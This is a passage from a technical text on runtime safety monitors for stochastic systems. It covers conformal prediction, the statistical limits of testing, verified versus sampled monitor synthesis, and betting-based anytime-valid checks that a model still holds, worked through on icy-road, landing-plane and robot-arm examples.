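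The assumption about p means that the run must be long when the danger is rare. If a possible transition may have a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the run must leave every state in the group about 46,000 times to reach a score of 100. The method also doesn't work with the icy road's real sensor, which gives the same reading for ice and the ditch. Fischer lists partial information about the state as future work. Even with full information, the verdict covers only what eventually happens in the run, not what happens in the next few seconds.

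### Calibrating a predictor with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs neither a list of states nor any probabilities. Engineers train a predictor by any method and then measure its errors on calibration runs, which they have kept out of the training. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the standard procedure:

1. Give each of the n calibration runs a score that measures how wrong the prediction was.
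2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, and compute k = (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
3. Take the k-th smallest score as the margin of error for new predictions.

For the landing plane, the predictor might forecast the smallest distance between the plane and the vehicle during the landing. The score is the forecast minus the actual distance, so a high score means the forecast was too optimistic. With 19 calibration runs and α = 0.1, k is 18. Suppose the 18th smallest score is 40 metres and the plane must stay at least 100 metres from the vehicle. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the forecast is below 140 metres.

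The guarantee requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that all orderings of the 20 runs are equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and in 18 of them it is no higher than the margin. The monitor therefore fails to raise an alarm before a violation in at most 10 per cent of landings. This finite-sample guarantee holds however bad the predictor is. It doesn't limit needless alarms, however, and a bad predictor leads to a larger margin and more of them.

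The 10 per cent is a share of all landings, not just the dangerous ones. If only 5 per cent of landings would violate the minimum distance, a monitor that never raises an alarm also satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee is useful only if α is well below the rate of violations, and a small α requires many calibration runs. For α = 0.001, with fewer than 999 runs, k exceeds the number of runs and the procedure gives no finite margin.

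The guarantee is also an average over different conditions. Suppose a tenth of landings take place in fog. A margin that is large enough in 95 per cent of clear landings but only 45 per cent of foggy ones is still large enough in 90 per cent of all landings. Trace risk is more specific because it depends on the particular readings received, but computing it requires a model.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 19 runs, about one set in twelve gives a margin that covers fewer than 80 per cent of new landings. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a bound for the particular set the engineers have. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most α + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). For 1,000 calibration runs, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 14 per cent.

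Readings within a single run are not exchangeable, since each depends on the one before. A monitor that makes a new forecast at every step can get around this by giving each calibration run one score, such as its largest error at any step. The margin then covers all the forecasts in a new run at once. A harder problem arises if the runs in deployment differ from the calibration runs, for example because the engineers calibrated the predictor in a simulator. Several versions of conformal prediction deal with such shifts:

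- The paper on early stopping proves that the error rate rises by at most ρ if the shift changes the probability of any event by at most ρ. For a total error rate of 10 per cent and ρ = 0.05, the engineers must calibrate with α = 0.05. In the landing example, the margin becomes the largest of the 19 scores. If ρ is 0.1 or more, they can't reach 10 per cent this way.
- *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that enlarges the margin according to a bound on the statistical distance between the two sets of conditions. It triggers a safety override if any trajectory within the margin would violate the specification.
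- If only the mix of situations has changed, engineers can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble those in deployment. Twice as much fog would double the weight of the foggy runs relative to the clear ones.

All of these require some knowledge of the shift before it happens. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) explains that this is hard to avoid because the monitor must set its margin before it observes the outcome. A sudden, unforeseen change can therefore make the next prediction wrong with probability close to 1.

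## Testing a finished monitor, and what synthesis adds

Engineers can test a finished monitor without knowing how it works by running it on many executions and comparing its verdicts with reference verdicts. This method works for every kind of monitor, including neural networks that no verifier can handle. The strength of this evidence depends on the source of the reference verdicts and the number of executions.

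### Testing against the model and testing against outcomes

In conformance testing, a program samples traces from the HMM, uses the model to compute the risk of each, and checks whether the monitor gives the verdict that the thresholds require. Every disagreement is a missed or false alarm. Outcome testing compares the alarms with what happened in simulated or recorded runs. It needs no HMM, but even a correct monitor makes mistakes by this standard. A trace with a risk of 0.10 ends in danger one time in ten, so either verdict on it will sometimes be wrong.

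Suppose 8,000 cars drive along the icy road until each sensor has given four readings. The cars produce only three traces:

| Trace | Cars | Cars in the ditch | Trace risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry, icy, icy, dry | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| dry, icy, dry, icy | 3,600 | 360 | 0.10 |
| dry, icy, icy, icy | 3,500 | 3,050 | 0.87 |

The threshold then determines the errors at the fourth reading:

| Threshold | Cars in the ditch without an alarm | Cars on the road with an alarm |
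|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 of 3,410 | 3,690 of 4,590 (80%) |
| 0.25 | 360 of 3,410 (11%) | 450 of 4,590 (10%) |
| 0.90 | 3,410 of 3,410 (100%) | 0 of 4,590 |

Each row describes a monitor that is correct for its threshold. The errors come from the sensor, and a table like this helps a designer decide which to accept. If the monitor outputs a risk estimate, one set of runs can fill in every row. A synthesised automaton has its threshold built in, so each row would need a new synthesis.

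Recorded runs are also less informative if the monitor's alarms could trigger the fallback. When an alarm causes a go-around, engineers can't tell whether the landing would have ended in a collision. They can avoid this problem by running a new monitor with its alarms disconnected from the fallback.

### What a test without failures proves

Suppose a monitor misses an alarm in a fraction p of runs. The chance that n independent runs include no missed alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. If a test of n runs finds no missed alarm, engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n.

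The same formula gives the chance that a test misses a particular trace. The last column below assumes that the monitor fails on only one trace, which occurs once in 100,000 runs.

| Runs without a missed alarm | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Chance of overlooking the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 37% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 0.005% |
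| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | practically 0 |

These limits are shares of all runs. If only one landing in 1,000 calls for an alarm, 100,000 landings contain about 100 such cases. If the monitor raises an alarm in all of them, that shows only that it misses at most about 3 per cent of the alarms it should raise.

The runs must also be independent and resemble real operation, so 10,000 camera images from a single drive do not count as 10,000 runs. If engineers repair a fault found during the test, the count goes back to zero, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

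### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation often requires that a critical system fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that this requirement is not excessive. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

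Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing a single copy would wait more than a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, they would still wait 114 years.

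Extrapolating from past repairs doesn't help much. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the probability of failure per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. If this trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no other evidence should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. Under their model of ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours is

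t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance of surviving as long again is therefore only one half. An observer who wants even odds of a billion further hours without a failure must first see a billion failure-free hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

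Greater computing power has since weakened one part of this argument. Van der Maas and Junges report learning an icy road monitor in 75 seconds when the only check was against 100,000 sampled traces of up to ten readings each, which is about 0.75 milliseconds per trace. At that speed, three billion traces would take 26 days on one processor thread and less than 40 minutes on a thousand. A test of that size could support a claim of at most one missed alarm per billion runs of the model.

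It would not support the same claim about a real road. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on the debate and agreed that simulation had made very long tests feasible, but argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test software and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. They also held that the limit to what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence, and rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that it is a fixed number.

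### How a proof and a test support each other

A proof that a monitor has no faults is a different kind of evidence from a low failure count. Littlewood and Strigini describe such a proof as evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the system will never fail because of a design fault. Combined with this proof, a test without failures is stronger evidence than it would be on its own.

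Suppose a synthesis tool has already produced ten monitors and none ever failed in service. If we knew nothing else about the tool, a formula in their 1993 paper gives a probability of (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 11/12, that the next monitor is also perfect. That monitor then passes n test runs. If it is perfect, it will pass the next n too. If it is faulty, the worst case is a fault that n runs reveal about half the time, since a more frequent fault would probably have shown up already and a rarer one will probably stay hidden. Bayes' rule then gives a chance of at most 2.2 per cent that the monitor fails in the next n runs, compared with 50 per cent for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the monitor or the tool.

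However, the limit rises back towards 1 in 12 over a period much longer than the test, because no test can rule out a fault too rare to appear in it. Confidence in a fleet over its whole lifetime therefore depends mainly on how much one trusts the proof and the model. Evidence on this is scarce, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

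### Searching for failures deliberately

Random sampling wastes most of its runs on ordinary situations. Falsification instead uses a directed search to find a run on which the monitor fails. For the landing plane, a search program might vary the vehicle's speed, its starting time and the sensor errors in a simulator. After each run, it records the smallest distance between plane and vehicle while the monitor was silent. It keeps the changes that reduce this distance and stops when the distance falls below the permitted minimum.

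When a search finds a failure, engineers can replay and study that run, but a search that finds none puts no limit on the failure rate, because it didn't sample runs at their natural frequency. Falsification also needs a score that improves as a failure gets closer. Suppose a programming error makes the onboard program freeze at the 24th dry reading on the icy road. The 23 readings before it look normal, so the score doesn't improve as the search approaches the failure.

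Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator to make failures common and then corrects for the change. If P is the original probability of a run and Q is its probability in the altered simulator, each failing run gets weight P/Q. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs.

In the frozen program, a car that has left one dry stretch reaches another with probability 0.9 · 2/3 = 0.6, where 2/3 is the chance that a car on ice gets back to dry road before sliding off. A long run therefore includes 24 dry readings with probability 0.6²³, or about 8 in a million. After that, the frozen monitor is sure to miss an alarm, because every car eventually ends in the ditch. A test of 100,000 ordinary runs has a 45 per cent chance of missing the error.

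If the simulator is altered so that no car slides off and a car on ice moves to dry road with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, every run that is long enough exposes the error. Each return to dry road multiplies the run's weight by (0.9/1) · (0.5/0.75) = 0.6, while staying on ice multiplies it by 1. Every such run therefore has a weight of exactly 0.6²³, so a single run is enough to find the failure and calculate its true probability.

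Real cases are usually harder, because choosing the best altered probabilities requires already knowing how the failure happens. A poor choice can produce an estimate that looks stable but is far too low, since the few runs with large weights may never appear. The method also needs the original probabilities, so if those are wrong in the model, the estimated failure rate will be wrong too.

Importance sampling can help build a monitor as well as test one. Babaee Cheshmeahmadrezaee (2019), in *Predictive Runtime Verification of Stochastic Systems*, used it to train models that predict rare failures, which seldom appear in ordinary training runs. The dissertation reports that this required no additional samples and did not reduce prediction accuracy.

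### The same learner with and without a verifier

Van der Maas and Junges compared proof and sampling directly by running two versions of L* on 38 benchmarks. One version checked each candidate monitor with the verifier, ToVer. The other accepted a candidate if it gave the right verdict on up to 100,000 sampled traces.

The version without a verifier ran out of time or memory on 4 of the 38 benchmarks. Of the 34 monitors it completed, 6 had missed alarms and none had false alarms. The verified version always produced a correct monitor when it finished, as verification guarantees.

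Each of the six faulty monitors stayed silent on some trace with a risk of 1.00, meaning that danger was certain or almost certain, even though both thresholds were 0.3. The table shows all six, followed by three benchmarks on which both versions were correct.

| Model (states) | Highest risk without an alarm, tests only | Monitor states, verified | Monitor states, tests only | Learning time, verified | Learning time, tests only |
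|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing plane (88) | 1.00 | 209 | 261 | 14,679 s | 441 s |
| Landing plane (145) | 1.00 | 180 | 320 | 3,556 s | 1,005 s |
| Landing plane (176) | 1.00 | 193 | 263 | 35,226 s | 681 s |
| Landing plane (290) | 1.00 | 244 | 313 | 7,109 s | 1,638 s |
| Refuelling robot (139) | 1.00 | 39 | 42 | 40 s | 142 s |
| Refuelling robot (277) | 1.00 | 41 | 40 | 66 s | 155 s |
| Landing plane (128) | 0.30 | 394 | 655 | 16,014 s | 2,614 s |
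| Two robots, limited view (385) | 0.27 | 288 | 356 | 3,209 s | 4,797 s |
| Snakes and Ladders, ten readings (101) | 0.21 | 17 | 33 | 2 s | 301 s |

The sampling test probably failed because the traces it missed are so improbable. The 145-state landing plane model has about 1.2 million traces, if the published count is read as a power of e. A sample of 100,000 can include at most a twelfth of them, and mostly includes the common ones. In a separate experiment on landing plane models, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 traces reduced false alarms but not missed alarms.

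Testing one candidate after another also weakens the statistical claim, because each new test is another chance for a faulty monitor to pass by luck. On the 88-state model of a landing plane, the learner submitted 57 candidates. To be 95 per cent confident about the one that finally passes, engineers have to allow for all 57, which raises the limit from 3 to about 7 missed alarms in 100,000 runs.

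Neither version was always faster. On the 176-state landing plane, the verified version took about 52 times as long as the version without a verifier. On Snakes and Ladders with ten readings, the verified version took 2 seconds and the other took 301. The version without a verifier has a high minimum running time because it must draw all 100,000 samples before it accepts anything. On the icy road with a horizon of three readings, it spent 28 seconds repeatedly sampling the same four traces, while the verified version finished within a second.

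Van der Maas and Junges also report that the verified monitors are up to five times smaller than the unverified ones, largely because only verified monitors can use a gap between the thresholds. For the landing-plane model with 256 states, the unverified monitor has 673 states, while the verified one with a gap has 138. For the refuelling-robots model, the two monitors are nearly the same size.

The verified version also tests first, which avoids the fixed overhead of preparing the verifier's input for an obviously bad candidate. A sample of 100 traces has a 95 per cent chance of exposing any fault that affects 3 per cent of traces. This leaves mainly rarer faults for the verifier, which often finds them quickly. On the 145-state model of a landing plane, it took 2 and 6 seconds to refute two candidates that raised no alarm at a risk of 1.00. Proving the final monitor free of missed alarms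 took 4 minutes.

### What the comparison leaves open

Both versions took their verdicts from the same HMM, so a mistake in it would have affected both equally. The experiment therefore isolates proof's ability to find errors that sampling misses. It gives no evidence about how either monitor would perform on a real plane.

Engineers do not have to synthesise a monitor to prove it correct. The verifier accepts any finite automaton, including a hand-written one, so they could build the monitor by any method and prove it correct afterwards, provided that they have a model and the search finishes. The advantage of synthesis is that a failed proof automatically leads to a better candidate.

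The benchmarks were also small, and most had horizons of around ten readings. A comparison at a hundred readings would be more interesting, because sampling is still easy at that length but proof becomes impractical.

### When rare errors matter

A monitor is incorrect by definition if it misses an alarm on even one trace, however rarely that trace occurs. Random testing instead weights errors by how often they occur. The appropriate standard depends on what the monitor is for.

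How often a missed trace occurs matters if the aim is to limit the expected number of accidents. Suppose an airline network has a million landings a year. A missed trace with a risk of 1 that occurs once in 100,000 landings would lead to about ten accidents a year. If it occurs once in a trillion landings, it would lead to about one accident in a million years, and adding states to the monitor to detect it would waste memory.

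A correct monitor may even be more dangerous than an incorrect one. On the icy road, a monitor with a threshold of 0.25 need not raise an alarm on "dry, icy", and that silence affects far more cars than a missed alarm on a rare trace. Lowering the threshold may therefore prevent more accidents than eliminating the last missed alarm.

A guarantee for every trace is more valuable when nobody knows the frequencies well. A sequence of sensor errors that the model treats as nearly impossible may become common when a camera lens gets dirty, or an attacker may produce it on purpose. If the model is an MDP, a tester must also specify how the driver makes choices before sampling, and testing with random choices reveals little about how the monitor handles a driver who consistently makes the worst one.

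Limiting how often false alarms happen is enough, because each one usually causes only an unnecessary stop or go-around, but even a rare missed alarm may kill people. This suggests using proof only to rule out missed alarms when computing time is short. On Snakes and Ladders with a horizon of 16 readings, ruling out false alarms took 4,854 seconds, more than three times as long as ruling out missed ones. The sampling tests were enough to remove false alarms from all 34 completed monitors.

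### Errors that only a real test can expose

Field tests are far too short to measure very low failure rates, but they can quickly expose a seriously wrong model. Suppose the true chance of sliding off the icy road from a dry stretch is 0.3, while the model says 0.1. In 50 drives, an observer should see about 15 cars leave the road at the first move. If the model were right, the probability of seeing 15 or more would be below 1 in 10,000. Even three billion simulated runs of the model would not reveal this error, because they would use the same wrong probability.

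Such tests can also reveal faults in sensors and hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris. Engineers specified 20 requirements, including a valid image of the target and the right amount of force. They verified parts of the design and attached runtime monitors, which detected the faults they injected. Tests on the physical testbed also exposed hardware limits that affected requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

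Fault injection lets engineers test a rare condition without waiting for it to arise. Before the LaGuardia collision, a test with several vehicles parked close together without transponders might have shown that the surveillance system lost track of them, but someone would have had to think of testing that arrangement.

Tests of the finished program can also reveal coding errors, and they can be more thorough when the monitor is a finite automaton. The 394-state monitor for the landing plane has 12,608 transitions, so a test program can try every one and compare the result with the table that the verifier checked. These tests would still miss the error in the program that freezes at the 24th dry reading, because that program has a hidden counter that the automaton lacks. Ruling out such an error would require a proof about the compiled code, or at least some very long test runs.

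### Dividing the work between proof and testing

If a system has a usable model, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the model's predictions with recorded runs that played no part in building it. A proof based on a model that fails this check is worth little.
2. Test each candidate monitor on about 100 sampled traces, and repair or discard those that fail.
3. Use a verifier to rule out missed alarms up to the horizon. If the horizon is short, checking every trace may be quicker. If neither method finishes, use falsification and importance sampling, and claim only a statistical limit.
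4. Prove the absence of false alarms if time permits. Otherwise, limit their rate by sampling.
5. Test every transition of the compiled program, as well as readings that the model considers impossible and runs longer than the horizon.
6. Run the monitor silently on the real system, inject sensor faults, and compare its alarms with what happens.
7. Freeze the design and carry out a final test on new runs. The 3/n limit applies to this test, not to the earlier ones that engineers used to improve the monitor.

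The safety case should state the proof and the test results separately, because "no missed alarms on any trace of up to ten readings in this model" is a different claim from "no missed alarms in 3,000 real landings". The test result is still consistent with a missed-alarm rate of up to one in 1,000 landings, but it doesn't depend on the model being right.

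## Checking in deployment that the model still holds

A proof about a model stays valid when the real system changes, but it may no longer apply to that system. Suppose a car that reaches the icy road from a dry stretch slides off with probability 0.1, and worn tyres raise this to 0.3. A monitor proved correct for a threshold of 0.25 still raises no alarm on "dry, icy", although it now should. At the second reading, 300 of every 1,000 cars are in the ditch without an alarm, instead of 100. The monitor cannot detect the change, because every trace it reads is also possible in the old model.

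A second monitor can compare the system's behavior with the model's predictions. Engineers will want to check its result at every step, perhaps for years, but an ordinary statistical test loses its false-alarm guarantee when checked repeatedly. The methods below use anytime-valid tests, whose false-alarm bound holds no matter how often engineers check or when they stop.

### Betting against the model

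An anytime-valid test can work like a series of bets. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each step, places a bet at odds that would be fair if the model were right. In the icy road example, suppose for now that the monitor observes the cars' positions directly. Each time a car leaves a dry stretch, the bet multiplies the wealth by 3 if the car slides off and by 7/9 if it reaches the ice. If the model is right, the expected multiplier is 0.1 · 3 + 0.9 · 7/9 = 1, so the expected wealth stays at 1. If the real chance of sliding off is 0.3, the wealth typically grows by about 17 per cent per departure and passes 100 after about 30 departures.

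The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, shows why this threshold works:

1. If the model is right, the wealth starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value no higher than its current one.
2. Suppose the monitor stops betting at the alarm or after N steps, whichever comes first. Its expected final wealth is then at most 1.
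3. Let p be the probability of an alarm within N steps. The final wealth is at least 1/δ in those runs and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least p/δ.
4. Therefore p/δ ≤ 1, which means p ≤ δ. This is true for every N, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is also at most δ.

The monitor can use any betting rule that fixes each bet before the outcome. The argument is the same as for barrier functions, with wealth in place of the barrier's value.

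### Betting against a certificate

Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, apply this test to the certificates that prove safety for continuous systems. Such a proof relies on a condition about the certificate's expected change. For a barrier function, the expected value must not rise, and other certificates require it to fall by some minimum amount. A single rise proves nothing, because the system is random. The monitor therefore gives each step a score:

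W = (observed change − allowed change) / c,

where c is large enough that W never falls below −1. If the condition holds, the expected score is at most 0. The monitor stakes a fraction λ of its wealth, between 0 and 1, and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λW. By Ville's inequality, the probability of an alarm before the condition first fails is at most δ.

The running example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target. Each step moves it 0.01 units forwards, or backwards if it slips. On flat ground it slips with probability 1/4, so its distance to the target falls by 0.005 per step on average. That distance serves as a certificate that the robot will eventually arrive. But the real route crosses a hill where slips are more likely. With c = 0.02, a slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = +3/4 and a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −1/4. On flat ground the average score is zero.

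With a full stake (λ = 1), a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.75 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.75. For δ = 0.01, the alarm threshold is 100. Eight slips in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 88, and a ninth raises it to 154, which triggers the alarm. On flat ground, the chance that nine given steps are all slips is about 1 in 260,000.

A full stake works well only for large changes. If the hill raises the chance of a slip to 1/2, the wealth typically passes 100 after about 34 steps. If it raises the chance only to 5/16, a full stake loses about 2 per cent of the wealth per step, while a stake of 1/3 would reach 100 after about 460 steps. The size of the change is unknown, so the monitor sets each stake according to past scores. It can weight all past steps equally, or give more weight to recent steps or to steps that began in nearby states. It can also divide its wealth among several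 such strategies.

Another difficulty is that a monitor may lose most of its wealth before anything changes. Giacobbe and colleagues keep some wealth in reserve and use it to open new accounts at regular intervals. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), a paper on checking a model's calibration, describes a similar method that opens an account at every step τ with a share 1/(τ(τ + 1)) of the starting wealth. The shares add up to 1, so the false-alarm bound still holds, but an account opened at step 100 must grow by a factor of 10,100/δ to trigger the alarm on its own. For δ = 0.05, this takes about four times as long as growing by a factor of 20, which would be enough for an account that held all the starting wealth.

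### How quickly the certificate monitors raised an alarm

Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems whose dynamics they had changed. The table shows results for a heated building, a pair of water tanks, and an object that a controller steers by accelerating it. Each row covers 50 runs of at most 32,768 observations, with δ = 0.05. The last three columns each show results for one way of weighting past steps. They give the number of runs that had an alarm and, if at least half did, the median delay in observations.

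| Change | Steps that violate the condition | Equal weights | Recent steps | Nearby states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, heating 8% weaker | 25% | 0 | 0 | 50 (3,043) |
| Building, heating 12% weaker | 38% | 0 | 0 | 50 (732) |
| Tanks, extra inflow in 35% of steps | 5.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tanks, extra inflow in 45% of steps | 11% | 0 | 0 | 34 (28,507) |
| Steered object, control 5% weaker | 100% | 19 | 12 | 16 |
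| Steered object, control 20% weaker | 100% | 50 (2,241) | 50 (1,349) | 50 (2,264) |

In the building and the tanks, the condition fails only in some states and holds on average over the run. Equal weighting hides these violations in the average, but a monitor that gives more weight to nearby states can detect a region where the certificate has failed before. Across 18 changed settings of these three systems, this monitor raised an alarm in 84 per cent of runs, against 30 per cent with equal weights.

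The researchers also tested 16 pairs of neural controllers and certificates under disturbances such as gusts and faulty sensors. The monitor that favoured nearby states raised an alarm in 43 per cent of the runs, and the other two in about 11 per cent. Nobody had determined in how many runs the certificate actually failed, so these figures are not detection rates.

For many uses, the delays matter more than the percentages. At one observation per second, 732 observations take 12 minutes. That may be fast enough for a building that is slowly getting colder, but not for a plane about to land. A monitor for landings would need evidence from many flights.

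### A test on a robot arm

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* applies the same kind of bet to barrier functions that engineers have trained but not verified. After each step, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ · (new barrier value − old barrier value). The stake λ is at most 1 divided by the old barrier value, so the wealth cannot become negative.

If the monitor always stakes the maximum, its wealth is the current barrier value divided by the starting value. With an alarm threshold of 20, a run that starts at a barrier value of 0.1 would have to reach 2 to raise an alarm, although some unsafe states may have a value of only 1. The paper's adaptive rule raises the stake when the barrier value has recently been rising and bets nothing when it has been falling. The researchers compared the two rules on an invalid neural barrier, using 1,000 runs from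 each of 1,000 starting states. With a valid barrier, at most 5 per cent of runs may raise an alarm. The adaptive rule exceeded that limit from 79 per cent of the starting states, compared with 24 per cent for the maximum stake.

The paper also adapts the alarm threshold to runs of at most K steps, setting it to a^(K−t)/δ at step t. With a above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/δ, which prevents some early false alarms but can only delay detection. With a below 1, it starts low and rises, so alarms come sooner but the false-alarm bound is weaker. The researchers prove that no threshold fixed in advance can avoid this trade-off. If the threshold ever falls below 1/δ, the general bound of δ no longer holds.

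The researchers tested the monitor in simulation on π0.5, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements (a vision-language-action policy). The robot arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They injected six faults, such as rotating the movement commands by 90 degrees or pushing the hand with a constant force, and ran each fault 30 times. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes.

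| | Unsafe runs (of 180) | Completed tasks (of 180) |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 83 | 12 |
| Stop at the alarm, threshold starts low | 19 | 10 |
| Stop at the alarm, constant threshold | 40 | 10 |
| Stop at the alarm, threshold starts high | 65 | 12 |
| After correcting the policy | 1 | 101 |

With the low starting threshold, the stop cut the share of unsafe runs from 46 to 11 per cent. In one run with the wine bottle, the alarm came 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds, before the arm would have left the workspace. In many of the runs that the monitor failed to stop, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, less than two seconds. Evaluating the barrier and updating the wealth took 0.43 milliseconds per step, under 1 per cent of the 50 milliseconds between commands.

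Stopping the robot did not help it do its job, which required a repair. The researchers used recorded runs to estimate how each fault distorted the arm's movements, then adjusted the policy's commands to compensate.

None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm, which is encouraging but compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent. The proven bound for the low starting threshold is 27 per cent per run, and it assumes that the barrier was valid to begin with, which the researchers did not establish for the robot. Most of the faults were large, so a simple check of whether the arm moves where the policy sends it might have detected them as quickly.

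### Scoring the model's predictions

A bet can show that a model is wrong but doesn't directly measure how wrong. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that does. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model and the system it describes. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state, and after the step the monitor scores this prediction. One option is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, with the state that occurred counted as 1 and every other state as 0.

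The icy road model predicts that a car on a dry stretch will reach the ice with probability 0.9 and slide into the ditch with probability 0.1. The model scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 if the car reaches the ice and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 if it slides off. If the model is right, the average score is 0.18. If the real chance of sliding off is 0.3, the average is 0.50. Even a perfect model would average 0.42 on that road, because the outcome is harder to predict, so a high score alone does not prove that the model is wrong.

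The monitor reports the average score so far with a margin of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval it ever reports contains the true average expected score. With δ = 0.05, the paper's formula implies that the interval would exclude 0.18 after about 200 departures from a dry stretch. A bet designed for exactly this change would raise an alarm after about 20 departures, but it would give less information about the size of the error.

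Henzinger and colleagues also describe a version that compares two models on the same observations. They tested it on eight standard Markov chains by comparing a corrupted model with the true one. When they replaced each transition probability with its inverse and rescaled the results, the monitor identified the better model after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they added a little random noise instead, it needed 71 to 105 observations on five of the chains and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three. Another version gives more weight to the transitions that matter for the safety proof, such as an exit from a group of states that, according to the model, the system can never leave.

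An average score can hide an error completely. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves along a line of cells. In the model, each move succeeds with probability 0.75. Wind from the left raises this to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If the robot tries to move each way equally often, 75 per cent of its moves still succeed. The score depends only on the predicted probability of the outcome, not on the direction, so its average does not change.

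If the robot tries to go left 90 per cent of the time, a score-based monitor takes about 1,200 steps to detect the wind. A monitor that learns about every transition separately takes about 2,100 steps, because it has to estimate the wind afresh in each cell. A betting monitor that also uses the robot's position takes about 350 steps, compared with 130 for one that is given the wind in advance. The choice of which data the monitor uses can therefore matter as much as the choice of statistical method.

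Kurečka and colleagues' method also works for models that give a range for each probability, like those engineers learn from limited data. A bet is then fair if its expected multiplier is at most 1 for every probability within the range. This keeps the monitor from raising an alarm merely because the estimates are slightly off.

### Why there is no equal guarantee of detection

All of these methods bound the probability of error when the model or certificate is right. No method can guarantee that it will detect every failure, because a model can be wrong by an arbitrarily small amount or for an arbitrarily short time. The evidence that these methods detect realistic failures soon enough comes mainly from experiments.

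Theorems about detection do exist, but they depend on conditions that an operator can't check. Giacobbe and colleagues prove that if the expected score stays at or above ε for long enough, the scores never exceed 1, and the monitor stakes ε/2 at each step, an alarm comes with probability at least 1 − γ within

(8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ))

steps, where ρ is the wealth behind this bet when the violation starts. For ε = δ = γ = 0.05 and ρ = 1, this is about 19,000 steps. Halving ε quadruples that part of the wait which depends on it, and the monitor must also happen to use a suitable stake. Kurečka and colleagues prove that, as δ becomes very small, their monitor is asymptotically as fast as the best fixed bet of a certain kind. If no bet of that kind can exploit the error, the theorem gives no assurance of an alarm.

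A long period without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a model is right. It mostly rules out large, lasting errors that the chosen score or bet can detect.

### When the state is hidden

The certificate monitors and the alignment monitor require the system's full state. In the robot test, the barrier functions take 134 numbers directly from the simulator, including the exact positions of objects, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. The researchers leave partially observable systems to future work. This is a serious limitation because hidden states are the reason for using an HMM.

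Kurečka and colleagues' theory offers a way around this, because it also applies if the model predicts the next observation instead of the next state. Forward filtering computes these predictions for an HMM. After "dry, icy", the icy road model predicts that the next reading will be dry with probability 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45, and a monitor can bet using that probability. The false-alarm bound still holds, but detection takes longer. The table shows roughly how many departures from a dry stretch the best possible bet needs for δ = 0.01. In the last column, the monitor follows each car's readings until the car either returns to a dry stretch or has clearly left the road.

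| Real chance of sliding off (model: 0.1) | Car's position visible | Sensor readings only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30 | 130 |
| 0.20 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.15 | 380 | 2,000 |
| 0.11 | 8,500 | 50,000 |

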